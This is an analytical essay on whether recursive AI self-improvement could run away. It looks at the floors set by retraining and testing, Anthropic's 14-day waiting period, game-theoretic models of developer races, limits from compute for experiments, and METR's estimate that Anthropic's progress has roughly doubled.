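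Progress could be very fast without becoming infinite. Ord points out that a tenfold speedup with no further acceleration would produce as much progress each year as humans alone would make in a decade.

### Whether retraining sets the floor

A developer that trains every new model from scratch can't complete a cycle of self-improvement faster than a training run. Adding chips speeds this up only to a point, because training is a long series of weight updates and each one depends on those before it. Ord discusses a 2025 model by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson in which AI systems repeatedly make training faster for their successors. He expects training time to fall for a while and then reach a minimum that further work can't lower.

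Today's training times are probably well above that limit. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a developer with a fixed number of chips can train an equally good model in half the time, or train a better one in the same time. If the developer splits every gain evenly between faster training and better models, a three-month run shrinks to about a week after seven or eight doublings of efficiency. So retraining doesn't have to keep cycles at several months, but shortening it uses up efficiency gains that could have made models more capable.

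A developer can also put off pretraining a new model for a while by giving an existing one more reinforcement learning or a better harness. Both take less time than a pretraining run, so some gains could compound between runs. But if those gains level off, as they did in the harness experiments, further progress eventually has to wait for the next pretraining run.

The need to retrain therefore seems a good reason to doubt that cycle times can approach zero, but it is only weak evidence that progress will be slow. A forecast based on retraining time would require knowing the minimum length of a useful training run, which nobody has measured.

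### Stages people may refuse to shorten

In the six-month example, testing and review take up 17% of the original cycle, and 37% after coding and training speed up. If the other stages became instant, the cycle would still last the month needed for testing and review. That month would be a minimum cycle length, like the one-month floor in Solomonoff's model.

Companies set this floor themselves, unlike the limits imposed by the physics of chipmaking. A company can keep testing for a month because it wants to know what a model does before using it to build another. As the other stages shrink, cutting the testing becomes more tempting, because each week saved makes a larger difference to the pace.

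The amount of supervision and testing needed may also grow. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (2026) estimates how much research output people would have to supervise and gives several reasons why supervising it is difficult. It also argues that automated research is likely to speed up work on capabilities, including dangerous ones, much more than work on alignment, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. If so, a month of testing may be enough for one generation of systems but too little for the next.

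A company could instead keep the human approval stage but let it become a formality. Conitzer compares the problem with bail hearings, where a judge may hesitate to overrule an opaque AI system that has labeled someone "high-risk". People would find it even harder to overrule a superhuman AI arguing about a still more capable one. Requiring a person to approve each step will slow the loop only if that person has enough time and understanding to say no.

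### Anthropic's 14-day wait

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would lengthen its own development cycle. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Staff can still use it for safety and security work. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days and says the company may lengthen its own wait over time.

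A compulsory wait sets a minimum cycle time. If every other stage in Solomonoff's model took no time, a 90-day wait would allow about four doublings a year, a 60-day wait six, and a 14-day wait 26. Six doublings make a 64-fold gain, while 26 make a gain of about 67 million-fold. Even then, all three waits would rule out infinite growth, but the 14-day wait would hardly limit the pace in practice.

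The wait slows a developer less than a true floor would, because researchers can keep working with the previous model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tested the proposals in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. Both delays are much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei argued in September could greatly reduce the risk.

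Those figures depend on one model of how AI will develop, but the mechanism is plausible. During a wait, a developer loses only the extra work that the new model could have done compared with the old one. The wait therefore has the least effect when new models arrive often and each is only slightly better than the last.

The mathematician Olle Häggström reaches a similar conclusion without a simulation in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He supposes that there will be six more generations of Claude between the start of RSI and some critical level of ability. If each is delayed by at most 14 days, the total delay is at most 84 days. He compares the plan to slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the only safe course is to stop.

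Anthropic has taken other steps that may slow it more. It postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and paused the general release of new frontier models. It is also moving more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to alignment, security and safeguards, in addition to dozens already moved, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026). Amodei describes the voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

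Competition makes it harder for companies to slow down. In a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A company with a three-month lead would lose half of it in a six-week delay if its rivals kept going. Anthropic also listed its shares in November, and The Straits Times sees the gap between 14 days and 60 as a sign of the pressure on the company. The shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, so investors showed no obvious objection to a wait this short.

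### OpenAI and the case for a legal limit

OpenAI's leadership has supported slowing down in principle. Amodei first called on the industry to slow the growth of frontier capability in September 2026. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed within hours, as did Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. Parekh reports that Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed and that Washington then called the idea a hoax.

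Such agreement commits a company to very little. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and any delay at Anthropic gives it a chance to get ahead. Like Anthropic, OpenAI also has reason to fear that a rival will catch up during any delay of its own. The executives may well be sincere, but each would give up less by slowing down if the others had to do the same.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation with five elements, two of which would directly limit the pace of development. The first is a waiting period before developers could use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve the next one. The second would set capability thresholds and block the training or deployment of models whose safety and security had not improved to match. The remaining three cover risk assessments, testing and audits, and outside evaluators with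 the same access as employees.

A waiting period sets a minimum for T in the doubling-time formula, but developers could still make each model a bigger advance on the last. Ord warns that larger jumps between releases would take away society's chance to learn from the problems that intermediate models cause. Capability thresholds address the size of the jump, as would a monthly limit on capability gains, which Ord lists among the possible restrictions. But regulators would need a trustworthy measure of capability to enforce either, while they could check a waiting period using dates and records of who used the model for what.

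In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a call for the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research, according to *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026).

An American law would remove much of the pressure between American companies, but it would not bind Chinese ones. A country with a lead of six to 12 months could delay by 60 days once or twice and still be ahead, though perhaps not if it did so for every generation. Amodei therefore also wants tighter export controls on China and coordination with it on safety. These two aims conflict somewhat, since the controls are meant to hold back the same government whose cooperation he is asking for.

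### What it would take to pause

In June 2026, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or temporarily stop if other developers at or near the frontier did so too, in a way that everyone could verify. A full pause would require well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions. An agreement would also have to specify what triggers the pause, what ends it, and who decides.

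Press reports tended to leave out the conditions. Fortune (2026) described the company as urging an industry-wide pause, when it had asked for the option of one. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*, was more accurate, describing preparation for a coordinated slowdown if models begin to build their own successors.

Verification is the hardest condition to meet. Developers can hide a training run far more easily than a country can hide missile silos, and they use the same chips for many other purposes. A developer that secretly continues while others pause might take the lead, so the incentive to cheat is very strong. Anthropic cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as evidence that rivals can build verification systems, but notes that these systems and the trust behind them took decades to build.

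A company could immediately pause on its own. Anthropic argues that this would mostly change who leads, and that a slowdown might leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. This describes the danger fairly, but it is also a convenient argument for a company near the front. By November, Amodei was calling a pause infeasible and undesirable. He wrote that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that they couldn't.

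### Two parties deciding whether to start

The game theorist Conitzer shows that this competition is a Prisoner's Dilemma only at some levels of risk, although people often describe it as one. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each side does better by going ahead whatever the other does, but both would prefer that neither did.

In his model, two parties each decide whether to start RSI. A party that starts gets a benefit of 1, but starting also causes expected damage, h, which both parties suffer equally. The table gives one party's payoff for four versions of the game. In the first three, the damage doubles if both start. In the last, RSI is either disastrous or harmless no matter who starts it, so a second start adds no damage.

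| Damage | Both start | Only this party starts | Only the other starts | Neither starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds up, h = 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Adds up, h = 0.75 | −0.5 | 0.25 | −0.75 | 0 |
| Adds up, h = 1.5 | −2 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Does not add up, h = 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0 |

When damage adds up, starting changes a party's own payoff by 1 − h, whatever the other party does, so both start if h is below 1. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma only if h is between 0.5 and 1, where both parties start but end up worse off than if neither had. Below 0.5, both end up better off. Above 1, neither has a reason to start, and competition shouldn't push them into it.

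In the last row, by contrast, each party does best to hold back if the other does. If the other party starts, holding back no longer affects whether the disaster happens, so this party may as well start too and get the benefit. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt. Mutual restraint and a race are both stable, and each party's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies between the two assumptions about damage. He considers the last game closer to the argument people sometimes give for starting RSI, which is that someone else will do it anyway. He compares it to two neighbors in a house that may be extremely flammable. Both keep lighting candles because they have always done so, even after the only candles on sale become much larger. Similarly, AI developers may expect one another to go ahead with RSI simply because everyone went ahead with earlier,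 safer projects.

The terms an agreement needs depend on which game the developers are playing. In a Stag Hunt, reliable verification might be enough, because a party that can see the other holding back does not want to start. Anthropic's promise to pause if others verifiably do so makes sense in that game. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a party would want to start even after confirming that its rival was holding back, so an agreement would also need penalties.

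In the model, both developers agree about the risk, but real developers don't. If one puts h at 0.25 and the other at 1.5, and a second start adds no damage, the optimist starts whatever the pessimist does. The pessimist would have held back alongside a cautious rival, but now does better by starting too.

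## Whether computing power for experiments sets the limit

Developers that race ahead as fast as they can may still run short of computing power. Most research ideas fail, and researchers usually test them by training a model. Millions of AI researchers could easily think of more experiments than their developer's chips could run. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson considers this shortage the best objection to an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, though it doesn't convince him.

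### The objection, premise by premise

The argument that computing power for experiments sets the limit starts from the premise that researchers have to test their ideas, which is hard to dispute. Karpathy's autoresearch agent, for example, tested about 700 changes to find 20 that helped.

Tests also need a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to final training runs. The other 90% went to experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model. Estimates for Chinese companies are similar.

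The next premise is that computing power grows more slowly than AI labor. The world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. AI labor can grow much faster because a developer can make its software more efficient or move chips from other work. Chan and colleagues calculate that if AI systems matched expert researchers at today's running costs, one frontier developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ.

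AI systems that do research run on chips too, so they compete with experiments for the same hardware. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The company evidently thought the agents' extra work was worth more than other uses of those chips, though the share may have started out tiny.

The premises of this objection don't by themselves show that extra labor will soon add very little. A restaurant with one oven gains almost nothing from a hundredth cook, unless the cooks come up with dishes that need less oven time. The dispute is about how far AI researchers could similarly reduce the computing power their experiments need.

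### What ten times the labor is worth

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. Here it is roughly the percentage by which companies increase computing power per worker when chips become 1% cheaper relative to wages. Labor and compute are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. If they are complements, even unlimited labor can't raise the pace of research beyond a ceiling set by the available compute.

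Ryan Greenblatt uses an elasticity of exactly 1 in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

software progress = labor^0.55 × compute^0.45

With compute fixed, ten times the labor gives 10^0.55, or about 3.5 times the software progress. Ten times the labor here means that everyone works ten times as fast, which helps more than hiring ten times as many people. The exponents are Greenblatt's judgment, not measurements, and he thinks the one for labor could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, which would give 2 to 5 times the progress. He also attributes about a third of AI progress to larger training runs, which faster researchers don't affect, so 3.5 times the software progress would make overall progress about 2.7 times as fast.

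The usual formula for complements is:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is compute and L is labor, each set to 1 at today's level. The weight on compute is α, and the elasticity of substitution is 1/(1−ρ). With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes Y = 1/(0.5/K + 0.5/L). If compute stays at 1, ten times the labor gives 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8 times the progress. As labor grows without limit, 0.5/L approaches 0 and Y approaches 2. Amdahl's law gives the same result for a job that spends half its time on experiments nobody can speed up.

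The table shows the pace of software progress relative to today's as labor grows and compute stays fixed. The three columns on the right use equal weights.

| Labor | Greenblatt's formula | Elasticity 0.83 (ρ = −0.2) | Elasticity 0.71 (ρ = −0.4) | Elasticity 0.5 (ρ = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.5 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 100 times | 13 | 6.0 | 3.9 | 1.98 |
| 1,000 times | 45 | 10 | 4.9 | just under 2 |
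| Unlimited | no ceiling | 32 | 5.7 | 2 |

Greenblatt trusts his formula only for increases of less than about 30-fold, so the lower entries in that column are extrapolations. Davidson reports that economists' estimates of ρ for other industries range from −1.2 to −0.15, which implies ceilings from about 2 to 100. Critics of the idea of a software explosion have used an elasticity of about 0.7, taken from US manufacturing, which implies a ceiling near 6.

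A one-time jump in pace is different from progress that keeps accelerating. Whitfill and Wu worked out when growth would run away if compute stayed fixed and AI could do all the research:

- With an elasticity above 1, the returns to research, r, have to exceed 1, as in the simplest model.
- With an elasticity of exactly 1, r multiplied by labor's exponent has to exceed 1. An exponent of 0.55 would raise the threshold for r to about 1.8.
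- With an elasticity below 1, growth runs away only if ideas get easier to find as the field advances, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

Davidson and Houlden's median r of 1.2 already includes a discount for fixed compute, so it would be wrong to compare it with the threshold of 1.8.

### What developers' spending reveals

Whitfill and Wu also tried to measure the elasticity, using records from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper over that period, while researchers' pay did not. If companies responded by using far more compute per employee, the two inputs are probably good substitutes. The equation they fitted was:

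ln(compute per employee) = constant + elasticity × ln(wage / price of compute)

An estimate from 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, puts the elasticity at 2.58. If that is right, fixed compute would not prevent an intelligence explosion.

They then assumed that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models, rather than just computing power. A company's supply of these near-frontier experiments is its research compute divided by the compute of a frontier training run. Training runs grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even as chips got cheaper. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

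The same records therefore support opposite answers, depending on whether experiments have to be run near frontier scale. Neither estimate is reliable, because Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute and assumed that it was always a third of training compute. That assumption gives every company the same number of near-frontier experiments every year, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

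The first estimate is also sensitive to how chip prices are calculated. Another method lowers it to 0.89, which makes the inputs mild complements instead of substitutes. The paper describes this result as qualitatively similar, although 1 is the dividing line in its own theory. In practice, the change might not matter for a long time, because an elasticity of 0.89 with equal weights puts the ceiling at around 300 times today's pace. The near-frontier estimate stays close to zero or below it in every check in the paper, but all of those checks rely on the same assumption about research compute.

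No estimate from 2026 has settled the question. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the earlier findings inconclusive. They suggest estimating each input's exponent from its share of the budget, since the two should be equal if a company spends its money efficiently. They cite a 2024 estimate that researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of training models. With a labor exponent of a third, ten times the labor would produce about 2.2 times the progress, well below Greenblatt's 3.5. But the 2024 estimate covers the cost of particular models rather than a whole research budget, and budget shares don't show what would happen after a thousandfold change.

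Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) present a more pessimistic model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They assume that algorithmic progress depends on growth in computing power, so if compute grows half as fast, AI time horizons also grow half as fast. They compared models of different sizes in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families and found a similar, steady relationship between training compute and time horizon in both. This supports the model's link between training compute and ability, but it can't show whether a huge AI workforce could keep finding better algorithms on the same chips.

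A small gap in ability between developers with more and less computing power would not show that experiments are unimportant. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and companies with less compute find it harder to run experiments. But these companies can also learn from frontier models, for example by training on the models' outputs, which could keep the gap small even if experiments matter.

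The leading developers haven't obviously hit a limit yet. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR estimated Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic was also buying far more computing power at the time. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that this is to be expected, because AI help gives a company a strong incentive to expand its research compute. When labor and compute increase together, it is hard to tell what labor would have achieved alone. Better data may be coming, since Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, includes figures on how the company allocates compute.

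### Getting more from each experiment

AI researchers could reduce the number of experiments they need, or the computing power each one uses. Some of these savings happen only once. If bugs make a quarter of a developer's experiments useless, perfect code would give it a third more useful experiments, but there would then be no more to gain from fixing bugs.

Choosing better ideas to test has more potential, because most ideas fail. In Jaffe and Sherburn's test, Claude Opus 5.5 matched human experts' results using less than half the chip time. That saving equals about eight months of growth in the world's AI computing capacity, though the test covered only small problems with a clear score. Researchers can also stop an experiment as soon as it looks hopeless.

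Smaller experiments could save even more computing power. If developers could reliably predict full-scale results from runs at a thousandth of frontier scale, they could run a thousand tests with the computing power of one full-scale run. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small runs. Researchers use this method to derive scaling laws, the equations that predict a model's performance from its size and training data.

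Small runs are less reliable for judging new algorithms because they can undervalue a major advance like the Transformer. Epoch AI warned in February 2026 that much of the measured gain in software efficiency might come from a few such changes, which pay off mainly at large scale. The same analysis suggests that most software progress may come from better data rather than better algorithms. AI could do much of the work of improving data, but developers would still have to train models to find out whether the new data helped.

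Extrapolating from small experiments isn't enough to sustain an intelligence explosion if the experiments must stay at a fixed fraction of frontier scale. In Whitfill and Wu's model, being able to extrapolate from a thousandth of frontier scale multiplies the number of experiments by a thousand, but it doesn't change the conditions for runaway growth. To escape the limit, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolation, so that they could use experiments at smaller and smaller fractions of frontier scale.

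Efficiency gains, by contrast, can continue. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Davidson thinks this undermines the original objection, which treats the supply of experiments as fixed. If labor and experiments both grow in proportion to efficiency, the threshold for r returns to 1, no matter how poorly one substitutes for the other.

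More efficient algorithms do not increase the number of experiments a developer can run if those experiments have to be close to the scale of its frontier model. Better algorithms make the frontier model more capable too, and a test near its scale still uses the same fraction of the developer's chips.

Davidson responds that over the past decade, the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI computing power, so the world could run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments. If those experiments were a tight bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it didn't. This is good evidence against the strictest version of the objection, that extra researchers contribute nothing. It is weaker evidence about any particular company, because the leading developers may have gained a larger share of the world's chips while the total number of possible experiments fell.

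The low ceilings borrowed from other industries are also doubtful. The estimates behind them come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital typically varied by a factor of about two, and applying them to AI means extrapolating by a factor of thousands. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers smarter. Davidson cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. The median guess was six times faster. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but if the median is even roughly right for a fixed number of chips, a ceiling of 2 is far too low.

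Davidson concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. Limited compute would then make little difference early in an explosion but could stop it later. He treats the effect as minor until labor has grown more than a thousandfold, which seems a little generous. If labor and compute have equal weights, a thousandfold increase in labor makes progress about 10 times as fast if ρ is −0.2 and about 32 times as fast if ρ is 0. Overall, he gives a 10% to 40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year. The wide range is reasonable, since nobody has measured how well small experiments predict frontier results as models grow.

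### Chips, power and construction

A developer that runs short of computing power for experiments can also get more hardware. The quickest way is to take chips from other uses. Epoch AI estimates that most AI computing power probably doesn't go to frontier AI, so the leading companies can, for a while, expand their computing power faster than the world's supply grows. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. OpenAI's spending has been tripling each year.

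Leading developers can't sustain growth like this for long just by taking a larger share of the world's AI chips. Once they use most of them, they can expand only as fast as manufacturers produce more. Investment in AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI expects that greatly speeding up production would require dramatic changes to the economy.

AI could speed up chip design, but Amdahl's law applies here too. If a new chip takes 12 months to design and another 12 to manufacture and install, making design ten times as fast only cuts the total from 24 months to about 13. Chan and colleagues leave hardware out of their main analysis because manufacturing and construction are so slow.

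Better chip designs would still help in other ways. A chip that does twice as many calculations per watt doubles what a data center can do with the same electricity, so the developer doesn't have to wait for a new power plant. Older hardware also wouldn't limit the benefits of a good design for long, because when capacity grows 3.3-fold in a year, about 70% of it is less than a year old.

Design can do little about a shortage of factories, grid connections or building permits. AI might help engineers plan construction, but people and machines still have to do the building, and local opposition can stop a project entirely. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026. Over three years, developers have canceled projects worth $85 billion.

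Even if computing power limits experiments, progress would continue, because the limit rises as companies add hardware. In the example with an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited labor makes research twice as fast as today if compute stays fixed. If compute then grows 3.3-fold in a year, the ceiling rises from 2 to 6.6 times today's speed. At that growth rate, a tenfold increase in compute takes just under two years. Software research would keep speeding up, but chip production and construction would set the pace, rather than the ability of the AI researchers.

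Faster progress of this kind might not be recursive, because extra chips don't necessarily raise the reproduction number in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*. But a shortage of experiments can lower it, because fewer of the AI's ideas get through testing and into the next model. If useful experiments have to be near frontier scale, new chips relieve the shortage only when the developer uses them for more experiments. If it uses them to train a proportionally larger frontier model, each experiment also needs more computing power, and the developer can run no more of them than before.

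## How much AI has sped up AI development so far

The leading developers have gained more chips and more AI labor at the same time, and outsiders see only the finished models. In 2026 Anthropic let METR examine what happens before release. METR concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI probably accounted for most of the speedup. Outsiders can check part of the case for the doubling, but very little of the case that AI caused most of it.

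### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time evaluators working at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic also shared measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, and forecasts for a future model. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use AI models for free, mostly to analyze the data.

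*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself and that Anthropic could turn down individual requests. Midway through METR's work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

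METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Its reason was that this information could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

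### A doubling, give or take a lot

METR's headline judgment, shared by most of the team, is that Anthropic's pace on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled as of October 2026, compared with its pace from March 2024 to October 2025. Well-specified tasks have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade.

The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table compares how fast AECI scores have risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose in the earlier period, and gives METR's overall judgment.

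| Basis | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |

If the main estimate is right, Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it would have made in almost two at its old pace. But the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. To put easy and hard benchmarks on one scale, analysts must also assume a distribution of task difficulty. Alternative assumptions give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most fit the data about equally well. The scores alone therefore can't rule out a very small acceleration.

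METR gives two possible reasons why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look too steep, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

The unreleased models strengthen the case for a lasting change in the rate of progress. METR's data include them because it dated each model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that these models rule out the possibility that Mythos Preview was a single jump and that progress then returned to its old rate. The public models alone would leave that possibility open. METR says only that the unreleased models make a lasting change more plausible than a one-time jump. It also warns that Anthropic may have had an unusually slow stretch before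 late 2025, which would exaggerate any later increase.

### AI's share of the gain

METR is confident that training compute did not grow fast enough to explain the acceleration. This answers the objection that the jump at Mythos Preview may have come simply from Anthropic training a much larger model than usual.

METR thinks other factors probably played a large role in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. The 80% is a subjective guess, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much AI contributed. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. If AI supplied 80% of the extra progress in the main estimate, AI alone would have raised Anthropic's pace about 1.7-fold.

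The speedup so far mostly reflects people working with AI. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". The speedup is therefore evidence of partial recursive self-improvement at most.

### From doubled progress to ten times the labor

If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two, because researchers supply only part of what progress requires. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a three-step calculation to estimate how much more. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

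Cotra starts from effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency, and assumes that AI speeds up only the software while training compute keeps growing at its old rate. If software and training compute each supplied half of earlier progress, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress, since half of 3 plus half of 1 is 2. If software supplied two-thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about both the acceleration and AI's share of it.

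To convert the software speedup into a labor uplift, Cotra assumes that labor and experiment compute matter equally and that experiment compute also stayed on its old path. Both exponents in the labor-compute formula from the last section are then 0.5, so the labor uplift is the square of the software speedup. A speedup of 2 to 3 times therefore implies a labor uplift of 4 to 9 times.

Finally, Cotra accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, while the human workforce grows no faster than before, so AI has to contribute more and more to keep up the new pace. Cotra estimates that after several months the necessary uplift would be about 10.

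The calculation magnifies any error in the starting estimate. With equal shares and equal exponents, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for overall progress becomes about 2.6 to 25 for labor, even before the adjustment for harder ideas. The result also depends on the exponent for labor. Greenblatt's 0.55 would turn Cotra's range of 4 to 9 into 3.5 to 7.4, while one-third would turn it into 8 to 27. Cotra calls the result very uncertain and notes that it fits the average uplift of about 12 that Anthropic's staff report for themselves.

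### Why the extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year

Researchers who work ten times as fast should produce the next model sooner, and that model should speed them up further. Cotra writes that if this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

The time could be so short if each year's worth of progress doubled the pace. Starting at twice the old pace, the first year's worth would take six months, the next three months, and the one after that six weeks, so the whole infinite series would fit into 12 months. This is the same arithmetic as in Solomonoff's model, and it also assumes no minimum cycle time. The table adds the labor uplift that each pace would require if software supplied half of earlier progress and if labor and experiment compute mattered equally.

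| Overall pace | Time for a year's worth of old progress | Software pace needed | Labor uplift needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 6 months | 3 times | 9 times |
| 4 times | 3 months | 7 times | 49 times |
| 8 times | 6 weeks | 15 times | 225 times |

The weakest step is the assumption that the pace keeps doubling. METR compared an average rate after October 2025 with an average rate before it, which can't show whether the pace is still rising. Even if we generously assume that the pace doubled over the year, that doubling took about two years' worth of progress. If every later doubling also took two years' worth, the series of doublings would last 24 months instead of 12.

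The labor column is even harder to believe. The uplift would have to rise more than fivefold in the first six months. Anthropic's staff reported a median of 4 in March and an average of about 12 in October, so even their estimates only tripled in seven months. By Amdahl's law, the uplift could never exceed 100 if people still had to do 1% of the original work at their old speed. To reach 225, AI would have to take over nearly everything, including the choice of research questions, where it has shown the least ability.

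Cotra's argument is still worrying without the whole series, however. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the details. Even with no further acceleration, Anthropic would make about two years of progress every year.

### Experiment compute as a rival explanation

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in experiment compute. Tadepalli expects a company to expand its experiment compute as AI makes its researchers more productive. In the simplest case, AI makes researchers K times as productive and the company also expands its experiment compute K-fold. With Greenblatt's exponents, software progress then becomes K^0.55 × K^0.45, or K, times as fast, and labor accounts for only 55% of the gain.

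*Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (Barlark, 2026) applies this split to METR's 80%, attributing 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to extra experiment compute, with 20% left unexplained. Some of METR's interviews fit this account. One researcher said that code was no longer a bottleneck, only ideas and compute.

The calculation assumes that each extra chip costs the company the same as the last. In practice, a developer gives up more valuable uses as it takes more chips from paying customers, so it may stop well short of a K-fold increase. According to Barlark, Tadepalli finds that AI's share returns to 80% only if the cost of additional compute rises about 2.5-fold with every doubling. If labor and compute are complements, the share stays below 75% even when the cost rises fourfold. Anthropic might also have been slow to move its chips, but that explanation requires it to have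 made less than a third of the ideal adjustment after a full year.

These are strong reasons to doubt the 80%, but they don't establish the 44%, because nobody outside Anthropic knows how much its compute for experiments grew. An estimate by You has the company's total spending on compute rising about fourfold a year. That total includes compute for serving customers, and a steady rise would not explain a change of pace in October 2025.

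The two shares also measure slightly different things. If Anthropic bought more chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI was indirectly responsible for the whole gain. But the distinction between chips and AI labor matters a lot for forecasting, because a company can't multiply its chips as quickly as its AI labor. Tadepalli's assumption also removes the squaring from Cotra's second step. If experiment compute rose K-fold above its old path, a software speedup of 2 to 3 requires a labor uplift of only 2 to 3.

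### Benchmark tuning and lower forecasts

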